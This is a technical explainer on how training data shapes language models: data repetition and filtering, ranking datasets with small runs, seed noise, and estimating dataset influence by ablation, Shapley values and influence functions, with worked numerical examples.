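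Fang and colleagues also held the total number of training tokens constant and reduced the number of unique tokens. With too few unique tokens, DCLM-Baseline did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb. It could be repeated more times before falling behind if the model had many training tokens per parameter, and fewer times if a larger model was trained on the same number of tokens. Heavy repetition hurt all three datasets in the study similarly, as measured by loss on held-out text from C4, an older web dataset. When DCLM-Baseline stayed ahead despite repetition, it did so because its initial lead was large enough.

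Repetition can also be hidden inside a dataset, because a small random sample contains few of the duplicates in the full collection. Fang and colleagues tested how much this can matter by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, using samples of DCLM-Baseline. A uniform random sample gave a score of 44.4. When they kept or dropped each group of duplicates together, so that the sample was as repetitive as the full dataset, the score was 34.1. On MMLU, the scores were 42.2 percent and 25.1 percent, and the second is about what guessing would achieve. A short trial on a random sample can therefore make a repetitive dataset look better than it would in a run that uses all of it. The drop in a full run might be smaller than 10 points, since the model would also see many more different documents.

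### Newer evidence on filtering

Studies from 2026 disagree about how soon unfiltered text catches up with filtered text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto made five filtered versions of a small pool of about 670 million tokens of web text. Training on the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than training on any of the five, and it did so earlier for larger models. One filter kept only 2.1 percent of the pool, about 14 million tokens, which is very little training data even for a small model.

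*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for German. Models that repeated a strictly filtered subset kept a clear lead over models still seeing new, randomly chosen text, even well past four passes over the subset. Starting on more varied text and switching to the filtered subset later narrowed the gap but never closed it. The study also includes a billion-parameter model trained for 200 billion tokens, and concludes that larger models may gain from repetition for longer.

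The two studies thus suggest opposite effects of model size. The amount of text left after filtering could explain this, because a larger model can memorise 14 million tokens quickly but may keep learning from a larger subset. The studies also differ in language, filters and tests, so this explanation is a guess. Matlin and colleagues note that the evidence for such crossings in language models comes from limited pools of text and models of at most 7 to 9 billion parameters. A developer with trillions of tokens of good text might never reach the crossing.

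The model's architecture matters too. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than dense models, which use all of them. It compares five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and the unfiltered pool it was drawn from, ranging from entirely filtered to entirely unfiltered. New unfiltered text did better than repeated, strictly filtered text, but the paper concludes that a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both. This agrees with the worked example, in which the best plan used some of each pool.

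### Do small runs pick the right dataset?

Developers usually compare datasets by training small models, then train a much larger model on the best dataset. This changes the budget by a factor of tens or thousands, even if neither run repeats any text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small runs lead to the right choice of dataset. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 100 billion tokens. They used three random seeds for each combination of size and corpus, for a total of 1,050 models.

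For every pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether small models and billion-parameter models agreed on which corpus gave higher average accuracy across ten multiple-choice tests. Models with 150 million parameters agreed with the larger models on about 80 percent of the 300 pairs, or about 240, whereas guessing would average 150. Each small run uses 15 percent of the larger run's parameters and 15 percent of its tokens, so it needs only about 2 percent of the compute.

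Ranking corpora at one model size cannot predict that two of them will change places at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extending it to a billion parameters. None picked the better corpus more often than ranking at one size did with the same compute. One possible explanation is that few corpora really change places. The measured curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

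How well small models ranked the corpora depended heavily on the test. On an easy set of science questions, their rankings were good even with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their rankings were little better than chance until the models were as large as the target. On two programming tests that the small models could hardly ever pass, replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised the rankings from near chance to about 80 percent correct. Two sets of maths problems showed no such improvement.

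These results cover only one ratio of tokens to parameters. Repetition probably had little effect on them, because 100 billion tokens is a small fraction of many of the corpora. The 80 percent figure therefore may not hold for a dataset that will run out and have to be repeated in the final training run.

A dataset's rank can also change a great deal with model size. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared nine datasets at four model sizes, with 300 billion training tokens each. The ordinary web datasets kept roughly the same order from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters. But MixtureVitae, which contains much more maths, code and instructions, was near the bottom at the smallest size and almost level with FineWeb-Edu at the largest, where their average scores on 11 tests were 0.56 and 0.57.

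Most of that recovery came from two tests. MixtureVitae scored 0.39 on MMLU and 0.49 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, while FineWeb-Edu scored 0.26 and 0.21. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu still led, 0.64 to 0.59. The smallest models may have been unable to do MMLU and CommonsenseQA whatever their training data. If so, a small trial could not have detected MixtureVitae's advantage on them.

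### Identical settings are not neutral

DataDecide and open-sci-ref both give every dataset the same training settings at each model size. This can make a comparison unfair, because the best settings can depend on how many times the data is repeated. In the table of weight decays above, the usual setting was the best of the three for one pass but far from the best for ten. A researcher who used it for every run would have overstated how much repetition hurts the model by more than half.

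Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found the same difficulty without repetition. They trained one 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and another on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM-Baseline gave better loss and test results. At a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version did better on both.

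They explain this with a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on the test text, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the test loss curves. The change in test loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The term with $\eta$ measures how much the training data pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the test text. The term with $\eta^2$ is usually a penalty for overshooting when steps are too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$ is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, and $g^{\top} H g$ is 8 for A and 5 for B. With a learning rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.040 and B by 0.039. With a rate of 0.1, A lowers it by 0.060 and B by 0.065, so the ranking reverses.

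Wang and colleagues argue that we should judge a dataset by the best model it can produce once developers have tuned the settings for it, because developers do this tuning before an expensive run. Tuning every small run would take too much compute, so they propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes the penalty term negligible. They prove that this preserves the ranking of datasets for sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simple kind of network that is easier to analyse.

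To test the remedy, they assembled 23 training mixtures. Ten varied the sources in a large collection called the Pile, including six that left out one source each. Three were existing web datasets, six blended better and worse web text in different proportions, and four removed duplicates from DCLM-Baseline with different strictness. They ranked all 23 with small models, then with larger models tuned separately for each mixture. When the small models used ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between their results and those of a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. With rates below $10^{-4}$, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. The correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a billion-parameter model exceeded 0.95 at the very low rate.

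The evidence is strong for training in one pass, but Wang and colleagues did not test repeated data. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little from each example, so it would probably fail to show how much a tenth pass hurts. They also note that the ranking at very low rates mainly reflects how closely the training data resembles the test text. Most of their results use the loss on the Pile, where resemblance matters a lot, although the low learning rate also improved the agreement on most of their benchmarks.

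Nezhurina and colleagues argue for using the same settings on every dataset. If they tuned the settings separately for each one, they say, a dataset might win because someone had searched harder for good settings, and their models would be less useful as fixed reference points for other people's comparisons. They accept that their results therefore show how each dataset performs under the shared settings, not how well it could perform under its own. They chose the settings using runs on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, so the settings may suit those two datasets better than the others.

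Trying more settings for one dataset than for another can make the first look better even when the settings make no difference. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries ten equally good settings for dataset A and reports the highest score will overstate A by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, on average. If dataset B is identical but gets only one run, it will appear about 3 points worse on average. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every mixture the same tuning budget. Researchers can also retrain with the chosen settings and new seeds, and report only the new runs.

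The two approaches suit different purposes. Someone choosing data for a large run will tune the settings anyway, so they should follow Wang and colleagues, at least for the final few candidates. Measuring what a dataset did to a particular model requires the settings that model was trained with.

### Telling an effect from seed noise

To judge whether dataset A is really better than dataset B despite seed noise, we compare the difference between their average scores with its standard error:

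$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between runs on the same dataset, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of runs.

Magnusson and colleagues report that, for some corpora, the standard deviation between their billion-parameter runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks. Suppose dataset A averages 43 percent on one test and dataset B averages 40, with three runs each and a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4/3 + 4/3} \approx 1.63$ points, so the 95 percent interval for A's lead is $3 \pm 1.96 \times 1.63$, or −0.2 to 6.2 points. This interval includes zero, so we can't rule out that the datasets are equally good. If the researchers had to estimate the noise from these six runs alone, the multiplier would be 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval would widen to between −1.5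 and 7.5 points.

The next table gives the probability that the better dataset has the higher average, with the same 2-point standard deviation.

| True difference | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 64% | 73% | 87% |
| 2 points | 76% | 89% | 99% |
| 4 points | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

Establishing a difference takes more runs than guessing its direction. An 80 percent chance that the 95 percent interval excludes zero requires about $15.7\,s^2/\Delta^2$ runs per dataset, where $\Delta$ is the true difference. With a standard deviation $s$ of 2 points, each dataset needs 4 runs for a difference of 4 points, 16 for 2 points, and 63 for 1 point. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when that number is very small.

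Averaging over several tests takes far fewer runs. If the noise on ten tests were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$, and 7 runs each would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point. Noise on related tests is probably not independent, which would weaken the benefit. Still, 0.63 is close to the maximum of 0.65 points that Emami Gohari and colleagues found between samples of the same dataset. Their figure also includes variation in which documents were sampled, which is absent when only the seed changes.

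### Ranking many datasets from single runs

Comparing many datasets makes chance differences larger, because the researcher looks at the highest and lowest scores. If 25 equally good corpora get one run each and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 8 points above the worst and 4 points above the true value they all share. Averaging over ten tests reduces the standard deviation to 0.63 and the gaps to about 2.5 and 1.2 points, but the scores will still rank some corpora above others even though all are equally good.

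If the researcher instead tests all 300 pairs at the 5 percent level, about 15 will appear to differ although none do. Real corpora do differ, but the highest single score is likely to reflect chance as well as quality, so the top corpus's lead will usually shrink in later runs. A sensible procedure is to use single runs to discard the clearly poor candidates, then train the best few again with new seeds. The final comparison should exclude the scores used to select those few.

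Noise also affects the figures for small runs. Magnusson and colleagues judged which of two corpora was better by training three one-billion-parameter models on each. That judgment could be wrong when the corpora are nearly equal, so some of the small models' roughly 60 apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Choosing the wrong corpus from such a pair would also matter very little to a developer.

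A claim that the winner changes with the training budget needs its own test. Suppose A leads B by 3 points in short runs and trails by 2 points in long ones, again with three runs for each combination and a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the datasets changes by 5 points. This change combines four noisy averages, so its standard error is $2\sqrt{4/3} \approx 2.3$, and the change is just over two standard errors. The leads themselves are only 1.8 and 1.2 standard errors. The runs would therefore give fairly good evidence that a larger budget shifts the comparison towards B, but they would not establish which dataset is better at either budget.

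## Does removing a dataset give the same answer as training on it alone?

Removing a dataset from a mixture measures what it adds to the other data, while training on it alone measures its effect without that data. The two results can be completely different, even with a suitable budget and enough runs to average out the noise, because what a model learns from one dataset may overlap with or depend on what it learns from another.

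Two invented examples show both cases. In the first, A and B are copies of the same chemistry forum saved a few weeks apart, and the measure is the percentage of chemistry questions the model answers correctly. In the second, A is ordinary Welsh text, B is mathematics in English, and the measure is the percentage of maths questions in Welsh the model answers correctly.

| Training data | Two copies of a forum | Welsh text and English maths |
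|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 50 | 12 |
| B only | 50 | 12 |
| Both | 52 | 52 |

Training on either copy of the forum alone raises the score by 40 points, and deleting both copies lowers it by 42. Deleting just one lowers it by only 2, so a developer who tested deleting one copy at a time might conclude that the forum hardly matters. For the Welsh text and the English maths, deleting either one lowers the score by 40 points, but training on either alone raises it by only 2.

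A dataset is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when developers train without it, and *sufficient* if training on it alone produces the behaviour. Either copy of the forum is sufficient, so neither is necessary unless the other is deleted. Whether a dataset is necessary therefore depends on the rest of the mixture. The Welsh text and the maths are both necessary, but neither is sufficient. Sufficiency also depends on the starting model, because fine-tuning on one dataset alone still builds on everything the model learned in pretraining.

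### Eight kinds of preference data

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports both experiments for eight kinds of fine-tuning data, measuring how well the model detects injected thoughts. The researchers compute a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as bread, add it to the activations while the model is running, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the percentage of these trials in which the model reports a thought, minus the percentage in which it reports one when nothing was injected.

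The open model OLMo-3.1-32B scored −11.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, meaning it reported a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. The researchers then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. After DPO on 5,000 random pairs from all eight domains, the model scored +14.4 ± 1.6. The last column below gives the percentage of trials in which the model detected the thought and named the right concept.

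| Domain | Score without it | Score with it alone | Detected and named, with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 11.5 ± 2.3 | 3.8 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 1.1 |
| Language-processing tasks | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 2.5 | 5.2 ± 1.0 |
| Instruction following | 11.6 ± 2.2 | 10.5 ± 2.3 | 6.8 ± 1.1 |
| General | 13.1 ± 2.2 | 11.9 ± 2.3 | 6.4 ± 1.1 |
| Code | 14.2 ± 2.3 | 8.3 ± 2.2 | 3.4 ± 0.8 |
| Maths | 12.7 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 2.4 | 1.6 ± 0.6 |
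| Science | 11.9 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 2.3 | 5.4 ± 1.0 |
| Multilingual | 8.3 ± 2.3 | 14.9 ± 1.8 | 6.0 ± 1.1 |

Training on multilingual data alone was sufficient to score as high as the full mixture. But multilingual data wasn't necessary for most of the increase, since the model trained without it still reached +8.3, about three quarters of the way from −11.5 to +14.4.

For the other domains, the answer depends on how we define sufficiency. The paper's main text describes every domain as sufficient, but its table caption describes none as sufficient. All eight domains have positive scores, though the score for safety data is barely above zero. If sufficiency means matching the full mixture, multilingual data clearly passes and general data comes close.

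The domains overlap a great deal. The eight single-domain models' gains over the starting score of −11.5 add up to 164 points, more than six times the 25.9 points gained from training on all the domains together. The drops caused by removing each domain add up to 20.8 points, but this sum is very uncertain. Every drop is measured from the same full-mixture score, so an error of 1.6 points in that score would change the sum by 12.8 points.

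The two experiments also rank the domains differently. We calculate a rank correlation of about zero between the score from training on a domain alone and the drop from removing it. Noise may explain much of this, since most of the drops are no larger than about 3 points. Even the 6.1-point drop without multilingual data is only about 2.2 times its combined error, if the ranges in the table are standard errors. It is also the largest of eight drops, so chance may have inflated it. The ranges seem to cover variation in the test answers but not between training runs.

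Further runs suggest why no domain was necessary. When the researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs, the score was only +0.6 ± 2.8. When they trained on the preferred answers by ordinary fine-tuning, it was −13.5 ± 3.6. The model apparently needed to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers. Every domain contains that contrast, so removing one domain at a time could not have revealed its importance.

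The result also depends on the target measure. The model trained only on maths scored +7.8 for detection, but it detected and named the right concept in just 1.6 percent of trials, compared with 1.7 percent before any preference training. Maths data is therefore not sufficient for naming the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does not report how many pairs or training steps the single-domain and removal runs used. The standard run made one pass over its 5,000 pairs in batches of 8, for 625 updates. If the researchers drew 5,000 new pairs for every condition, all the runs were equally long. If they instead filtered the original 5,000, a single domain had 625 pairs on average, enough for about 78 updates, and the learning rate would still have been warming up for the first 50. Success after so few updates would be even stronger evidence that one domain is enough. But the ranking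 of domains would then partly reflect their sizes, and multilingual data might have come first because there was more of it.

### Averaging over all combinations

Training on one dataset alone and removing it from the full mixture are the two extremes of a larger set of experiments. We could also add the dataset to any combination of the others. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, averages over all these additions. Let $v(S)$ be the target measure after training on a combination $S$ of the $n$ datasets in the mixture $N$, with higher numbers being better. The value of dataset $i$ is

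$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of datasets in $S$. The bracket is the gain from adding dataset $i$, so it subtracts in the opposite order from the leave-dataset-out influence. The fraction is the probability that exactly the datasets in $S$ come before $i$ if we put all the datasets in random order. Training on $i$ alone and removing it from the full mixture each get a weight of $1/n$, and the combinations in between share the rest.

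For example, suppose A and B are identical datasets and C overlaps with them partly. Training on A, on B or on both raises the score by 6 points. C alone raises it by 4, and C with one or both of the others raises it by 7. There are six possible orders:

- A comes first in two of them and adds 6 points each time. In one order it comes after C but before B, and adds 3. In the other three orders B is already there, so A adds nothing. Its value is $(6+6+3)/6 = 2.5$, and B's is the same.
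- C comes first in two orders and adds 4 points each time. In the other four it adds 1. Its value is $(4+4+1+1+1+1)/6 = 2$.

| | Loss when removed from all three | Gain when used alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 16 | 7 |

Removal ranks C first, and training alone ranks it last by a wide margin. The Shapley values of the three datasets are close together. They add up to the 7 points the mixture gained, and Shapley values always add up to the total gain. Datasets that add the same amount to every combination also get equal values, a dataset that never adds anything gets zero, and the value for the sum of two scores is the sum of the values for each score. No other rule has all four properties.

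These properties make the Shapley value attractive for dividing credit, but it doesn't predict the result of any particular experiment. A developer who deleted B and kept the rest would lose nothing, although B's value is 2.5. Recalculating the values for A and C alone would then raise A's to 4.5.

The main obstacle is the number of training runs, because an exact calculation needs a model for every non-empty combination of datasets, or $2^n - 1$ models for $n$ datasets. Three datasets need 7 models, and the eight domains of preference data need 255, whereas the removal and single-domain experiments together needed only 17. The 25 corpora in DataDecide would need more than 33 million, before repeating any run with a new seed. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which datasets are added, but each addition they sample still normally requires two trained models,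 one with the added dataset and one without it.

### Copied and redundant data

The example with A, B and C also shows how copying a dataset changes the values. Suppose the mixture contains only A and C, with values of 4.5 and 2.5. The owner of A then submits an exact copy under the name B. The two copies together are now worth 5, and C's value falls to 2, although the model has not improved. If credit determined payment, the owner of A would earn more by submitting the copy, and the owner of C would earn less.

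Copying a dataset doesn't always raise its total value. If A and C were useful only together, like the Welsh text and the maths, and added 6 points as a pair, each would have a value of 3. With a second copy of A in the mixture, C's value would rise to 4 and the two copies of A would be worth 1 each, or 2 in total. This is because C would be more likely to come after at least one copy of A, and so would get credit for completing the pair more often.

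*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives a general result for redundant training examples. It assumes that the examples fall into clusters, and that a cluster contributes a fixed benefit $u$ once the training data contains at least one of its members. If examples are added in random order, an example adds $u$ only if it comes first in its cluster. In a cluster of $m$ examples, this has probability $1/m$, so each example has an average value of $u/m$. With equally useful clusters of three, two, two and one examples, the values per example are $u/3$, $u/2$, $u/2$ and $u$. Removing one example at a time from the full dataset would give a value of zero to every example except the one alone in its cluster.

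Examples in larger clusters therefore get smaller values, but each cluster as a whole still has value $u$. This makes low values a poor guide to what a developer can delete. A developer who deletes the lowest-valued examples first will delete all three members of the largest cluster before any others. The first two deletions do no harm, but the third removes everything the model could learn from that cluster.

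Brajovic and colleagues also tested this kind of deletion on small classification tasks with 1,000 training examples. They used the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every combination equally and penalises large clusters even more. Keeping the 10 percent of examples with the highest values gave lower accuracy than keeping a random 10 percent on the datasets nomao (71.0 percent against 81.2) and pol (60.7 against 71.0), but slightly higher accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 (43.8 against 42.0). Poor estimates of the values can't fully explain such failures. In another CIFAR-10 test, selecting examples by values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random selection once more than half the data was gone, while using values estimated from only 1,000 models still did slightly better than random.

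### How the value depends on size

When the datasets in a combination determine the length of training, adding a dataset lengthens the run, so the Shapley value includes the size confound. For example, suppose two datasets of 16 billion and 9 billion tokens have identical content, and a model's score is the square root of the number of training tokens in billions. The larger dataset alone gives a score of 4, the smaller alone gives 3, and both together give 5.

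| | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed, with shorter training | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, one pass over each combination | 3 | 2 |
| Same, with the larger dataset split into two equal files | 3.24 in total | 1.76 |
| Shapley value, every run using 9 billion tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The larger dataset gets more credit in the first three rows, although its text is no better. Per token, it gets about 12 percent more credit than the smaller one under removal, but about 16 percent less under the Shapley value. The two measures differ because the Shapley value includes the case where each dataset comes first, and the first tokens in either dataset are the most useful.

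With drop-and-shrink influence, as an earlier section showed, owners gain by combining their files. Here the owner of the larger dataset can go from 3 to 3.24 by splitting it in half, because at least one of the halves is more likely to come early in a random order than the whole dataset is.

If every combination instead trains on the same 9 billion tokens, every run scores 3 and the two datasets share the credit equally. The credit no longer depends on the datasets' sizes, but it still depends on the number of files. If the owner of the larger dataset split it in two, and the shared budget dropped to 8 billion tokens so that no file was repeated, the three files would be interchangeable and the owner would get two thirds of the credit instead of half. A budget larger than the smallest dataset would also bring back some of the effect of size, because that dataset would have to be repeated.

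When datasets differ in content, their sizes still matter under a common training budget, because size determines each dataset's share of the pooled data. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) derives how much size matters, assuming that the target measure depends only on the average composition of the pooled data, as it might in fixed-budget training without repetition.

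Adding a dataset with $n_i$ examples to a combination with $n_S$ examples moves that average towards the new dataset's own composition, by a fraction

$$\frac{n_i}{n_S + n_i}$$

of the distance between them. This fraction is simply the new dataset's share. As with fixed-budget removal, the change in the measure is to first order this share times an advantage, here called $c_i$, which compares dataset $i$ with the typical mixture. In a combination of $k$ other datasets with average size $\bar n$, the share is roughly $n_i/(k\bar n)$. Averaging over all the combination sizes, for $I$ datasets in total, gives

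$$\phi_i \approx n_i \cdot c_i \cdot \frac{1}{I\,\bar n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

The value is proportional to the dataset's size, but its sign depends on the content. If the content is exactly typical, $c_i$ is zero and so is the main term. The remainder includes the comparison with using no data at all, which produces the 1.5 points in the table.

In a mixture of 100 datasets, the last factor is about $0.052/\bar n$, so a dataset of twice the average size has a Shapley value of about $0.10\,c_i$. Removing it from the full mixture would change the measure by only about $0.02\,c_i$. The Shapley value is about five times as large because it includes small combinations of datasets, in which this dataset has a much larger share than in the real training run.

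The formula is reliable only for large numbers of datasets. As the number of datasets $I$ grows, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/I$, but the value shrinks almost as fast, so the relative error falls only as $1/\log I$. Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with up to 3,500 datasets and a simple mathematical function in place of a trained model. They acknowledge that their assumptions may not fit measures that come from complex training procedures, which would include language model training.

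### Nine sources of preference data

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate Shapley values for preference data with one training run per source. The paper divides UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, into nine sources by where the prompts came from. An exact calculation would need 511 models, but the paper trAins only nine for each starting model.

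The shortcut depends on defining training on several sources as training on one source after another, rather than on the pooled data. The preference loss compares the model being trained with a fixed *reference model*, which at each stage is the model from the previous stage. If every stage reached its exact optimum, each source would multiply the odds of one answer over another by a factor that did not depend on the earlier stages. For example, if one source doubled the odds of a polite answer over a rude one and another tripled them, both together would multiply the odds by six in either order.

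The log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ after training on a combination $S$ is then, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt,

$$\log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the model trained on source $i$ alone. In other words, the formula deduces the result of every combination from the single-source experiments.

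Real training stops short of the optimum, so the researchers checked whether order mattered in practice. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO, to train four small models on combinations of three, six and nine sources, with each combination in three different orders. Then they compared how strongly the models preferred one answer to another on 512 held-out pairs. Changing the order never shifted these preferences more than twice as much as retraining in the same order with a new seed. The formula's predictions also differed from the trained models by at most twice the seed difference. Order therefore had at most a modest effect in these tests, although a discrepancy of that size could still matter when comparing two sources with similar values.

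To calculate the values, Tamine and colleagues had each starting model write 16 short answers to every test prompt. For each of the 512 combinations, including the empty one, they used the formula to select the highest-scoring answer, then rated it with three reward models, which are models trained to rate answers. With Qwen2.5 as the starting model, the values from the three reward models broadly agreed. Most of the sources derived from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks, had values near zero. The values of the conversation datasets ShareGPT and UltraChat differed clearly from those of the other sources, mainly when the answers were rated with UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback.

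The results don't show that the FLAN text is less useful per example, because a larger source could have had more influence through more updates. The researchers kept the sources' original sizes and trained for up to three passes over each. The values also describe which of 16 existing answers a model would prefer, and the formula can't generate new ones.

The formula also overstates the effect of redundant data when datasets are pooled. If a source doubles the odds of an answer, the formula predicts that adding an exact copy will double them again, for a factor of four. Pooled training would still give a factor of two at the optimum, because including every pair twice doesn't change the proportions of the data. Training on the two copies sequentially would give a factor of four at the optimum, so the formula is correct for sequential training, but developers don't usually combine datasets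 that way.

The researchers compared sequential and pooled training on their smallest model (135 million parameters). The difference was 1.20 times the seed noise with three sources, 1.28 times with six and 1.43 times with nine. The two methods gave different results for which answer was better in 1.3, 2.2 and 3.0 percent of the test pairs, respectively. These gaps are small but grow with the number of sources. None of the nine sources was a deliberate copy of another.

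## Can a dataset's influence be estimated without retraining?

Removing each of eight datasets in turn requires training eight models, and an exact Shapley calculation requires 255. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate influence from an existing model or from short, reusable training runs. Most of these methods calculate how a dataset's examples change the model's parameters and how that change affects the target measure.

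### The group influence function

The standard estimate for a dataset Z in a training set of $N$ examples is

$$\hat I(Z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

It has four parts:

- $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on one example, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that loss fastest. In a finished model, the examples in Z hold the parameters back from moving this way. Without them, the parameters drift in this direction.
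- $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the finished model. Its inverse converts a push into a distance. The parameters move far where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it rises steeply.
- $1/N$ is the weight of one example in the average loss.
- $\nabla f(\theta)$ describes how the target measure responds to small changes in the parameters.

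A positive result predicts that the measure will rise when Z is removed, following the same sign convention as leave-dataset-out influence. The formula extrapolates linearly from the slope at the original weights, described in the first section, to the complete removal of Z.

The score sums over the examples in Z, so it estimates the dataset's total effect and depends on its size. If Z contains $k$ examples, the sum is $k$ times their average gradient, so the score is Z's share of the data times an average effect per example. If Pile-CC and Wikipedia had the same average effect, Pile-CC would score six times as high in Isonuma and Titov's unequal mixture. Averaging over the examples instead would estimate the effect per example and give both datasets the same score.

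The sum can also bring back the size confound if training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. At an exact minimum, all the gradients add up to zero, so a dataset with typical content has an average gradient near zero and scores about zero at any size. A language model trained for one pass has usually not reached a minimum, so its average gradient is not zero, and the eight shuffled files from the earlier example would get scores in proportion to their sizes.

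Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, changed the formula so that the total weight of the data stays constant. As the weight of Z falls, the weight of everything else rises. This divides the first-order estimate by $1-w$, where $w$ is Z's share. The total factor is then $w/(1-w)$, the same one we derived for fixed-budget retraining. Their derivation assumes a model at its minimum. If we drop that assumption and keep the average gradient of the whole mixture, $\bar g$, the estimate becomes

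$$\hat I(Z) = \frac{w}{1-w}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,(\bar g_Z - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g_Z$ is the average gradient of Z. The shuffled files would now all score about zero. This is only a rough guide for an unfinished model, because the Hessian formula describes how a minimum moves and the model is not at one.

### Two sources of error

A model with one parameter shows where the standard estimate goes wrong. Suppose the model predicts the same number $\theta$ for everything, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on an example $x$. The training data are seven zeros and three tens, so the best $\theta$ is their mean, 3. If we remove the tens and retrain, $\theta$ falls to 0. The loss on a test example of 10 then rises from 24.5 to 50, so the influence of the tens is 25.5.

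We can estimate this without retraining. Each ten has a gradient of $3 - 10 = -7$, so the gradients of the three tens sum to −21. The Hessian is 1. The standard formula divides −21 by the total number of examples, 10, and predicts a shift of −2.1. The gradient of the test loss is also −7, so the predicted influence is $-7 \times -2.1 = 14.7$.

| Method | Shift in the parameter | Change in test loss |
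|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate | −2.1 | 14.7 |
| Corrected shift | −3.0 | 21.0 |
| Corrected response of the test loss | −2.1 | 16.9 |
| Both corrections | −3.0 | 25.5 |
| Retraining | −3.0 | 25.5 |

The predicted shift is too small because only the seven remaining examples determine the new parameter, so we should have divided by 7 instead of 10. The predicted change in test loss is also too small because the formula assumes a constant slope, but the loss gets steeper as the parameter moves away from 10.

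In the logistic regression experiments from the first section, Koh and colleagues found that the estimates also tended to be too small, although they ranked the groups nearly correctly. The experiments used 1,700 groups for each dataset, including groups of examples with similar features, from one class, or with strong effects on a test case. To find the source of the error, they tried a better approximation called a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, as dividing by 7 does here. Its predictions were close to the results of retraining in most of their tests. The error therefore came mainly from the standard formula ignoring how removing the group changes the curvature.

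This error can also put groups in the wrong order. For a group made of $m$ copies of one example $x$, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton estimate equals the standard estimate divided by

$$1 - m\,\phi''\,x^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

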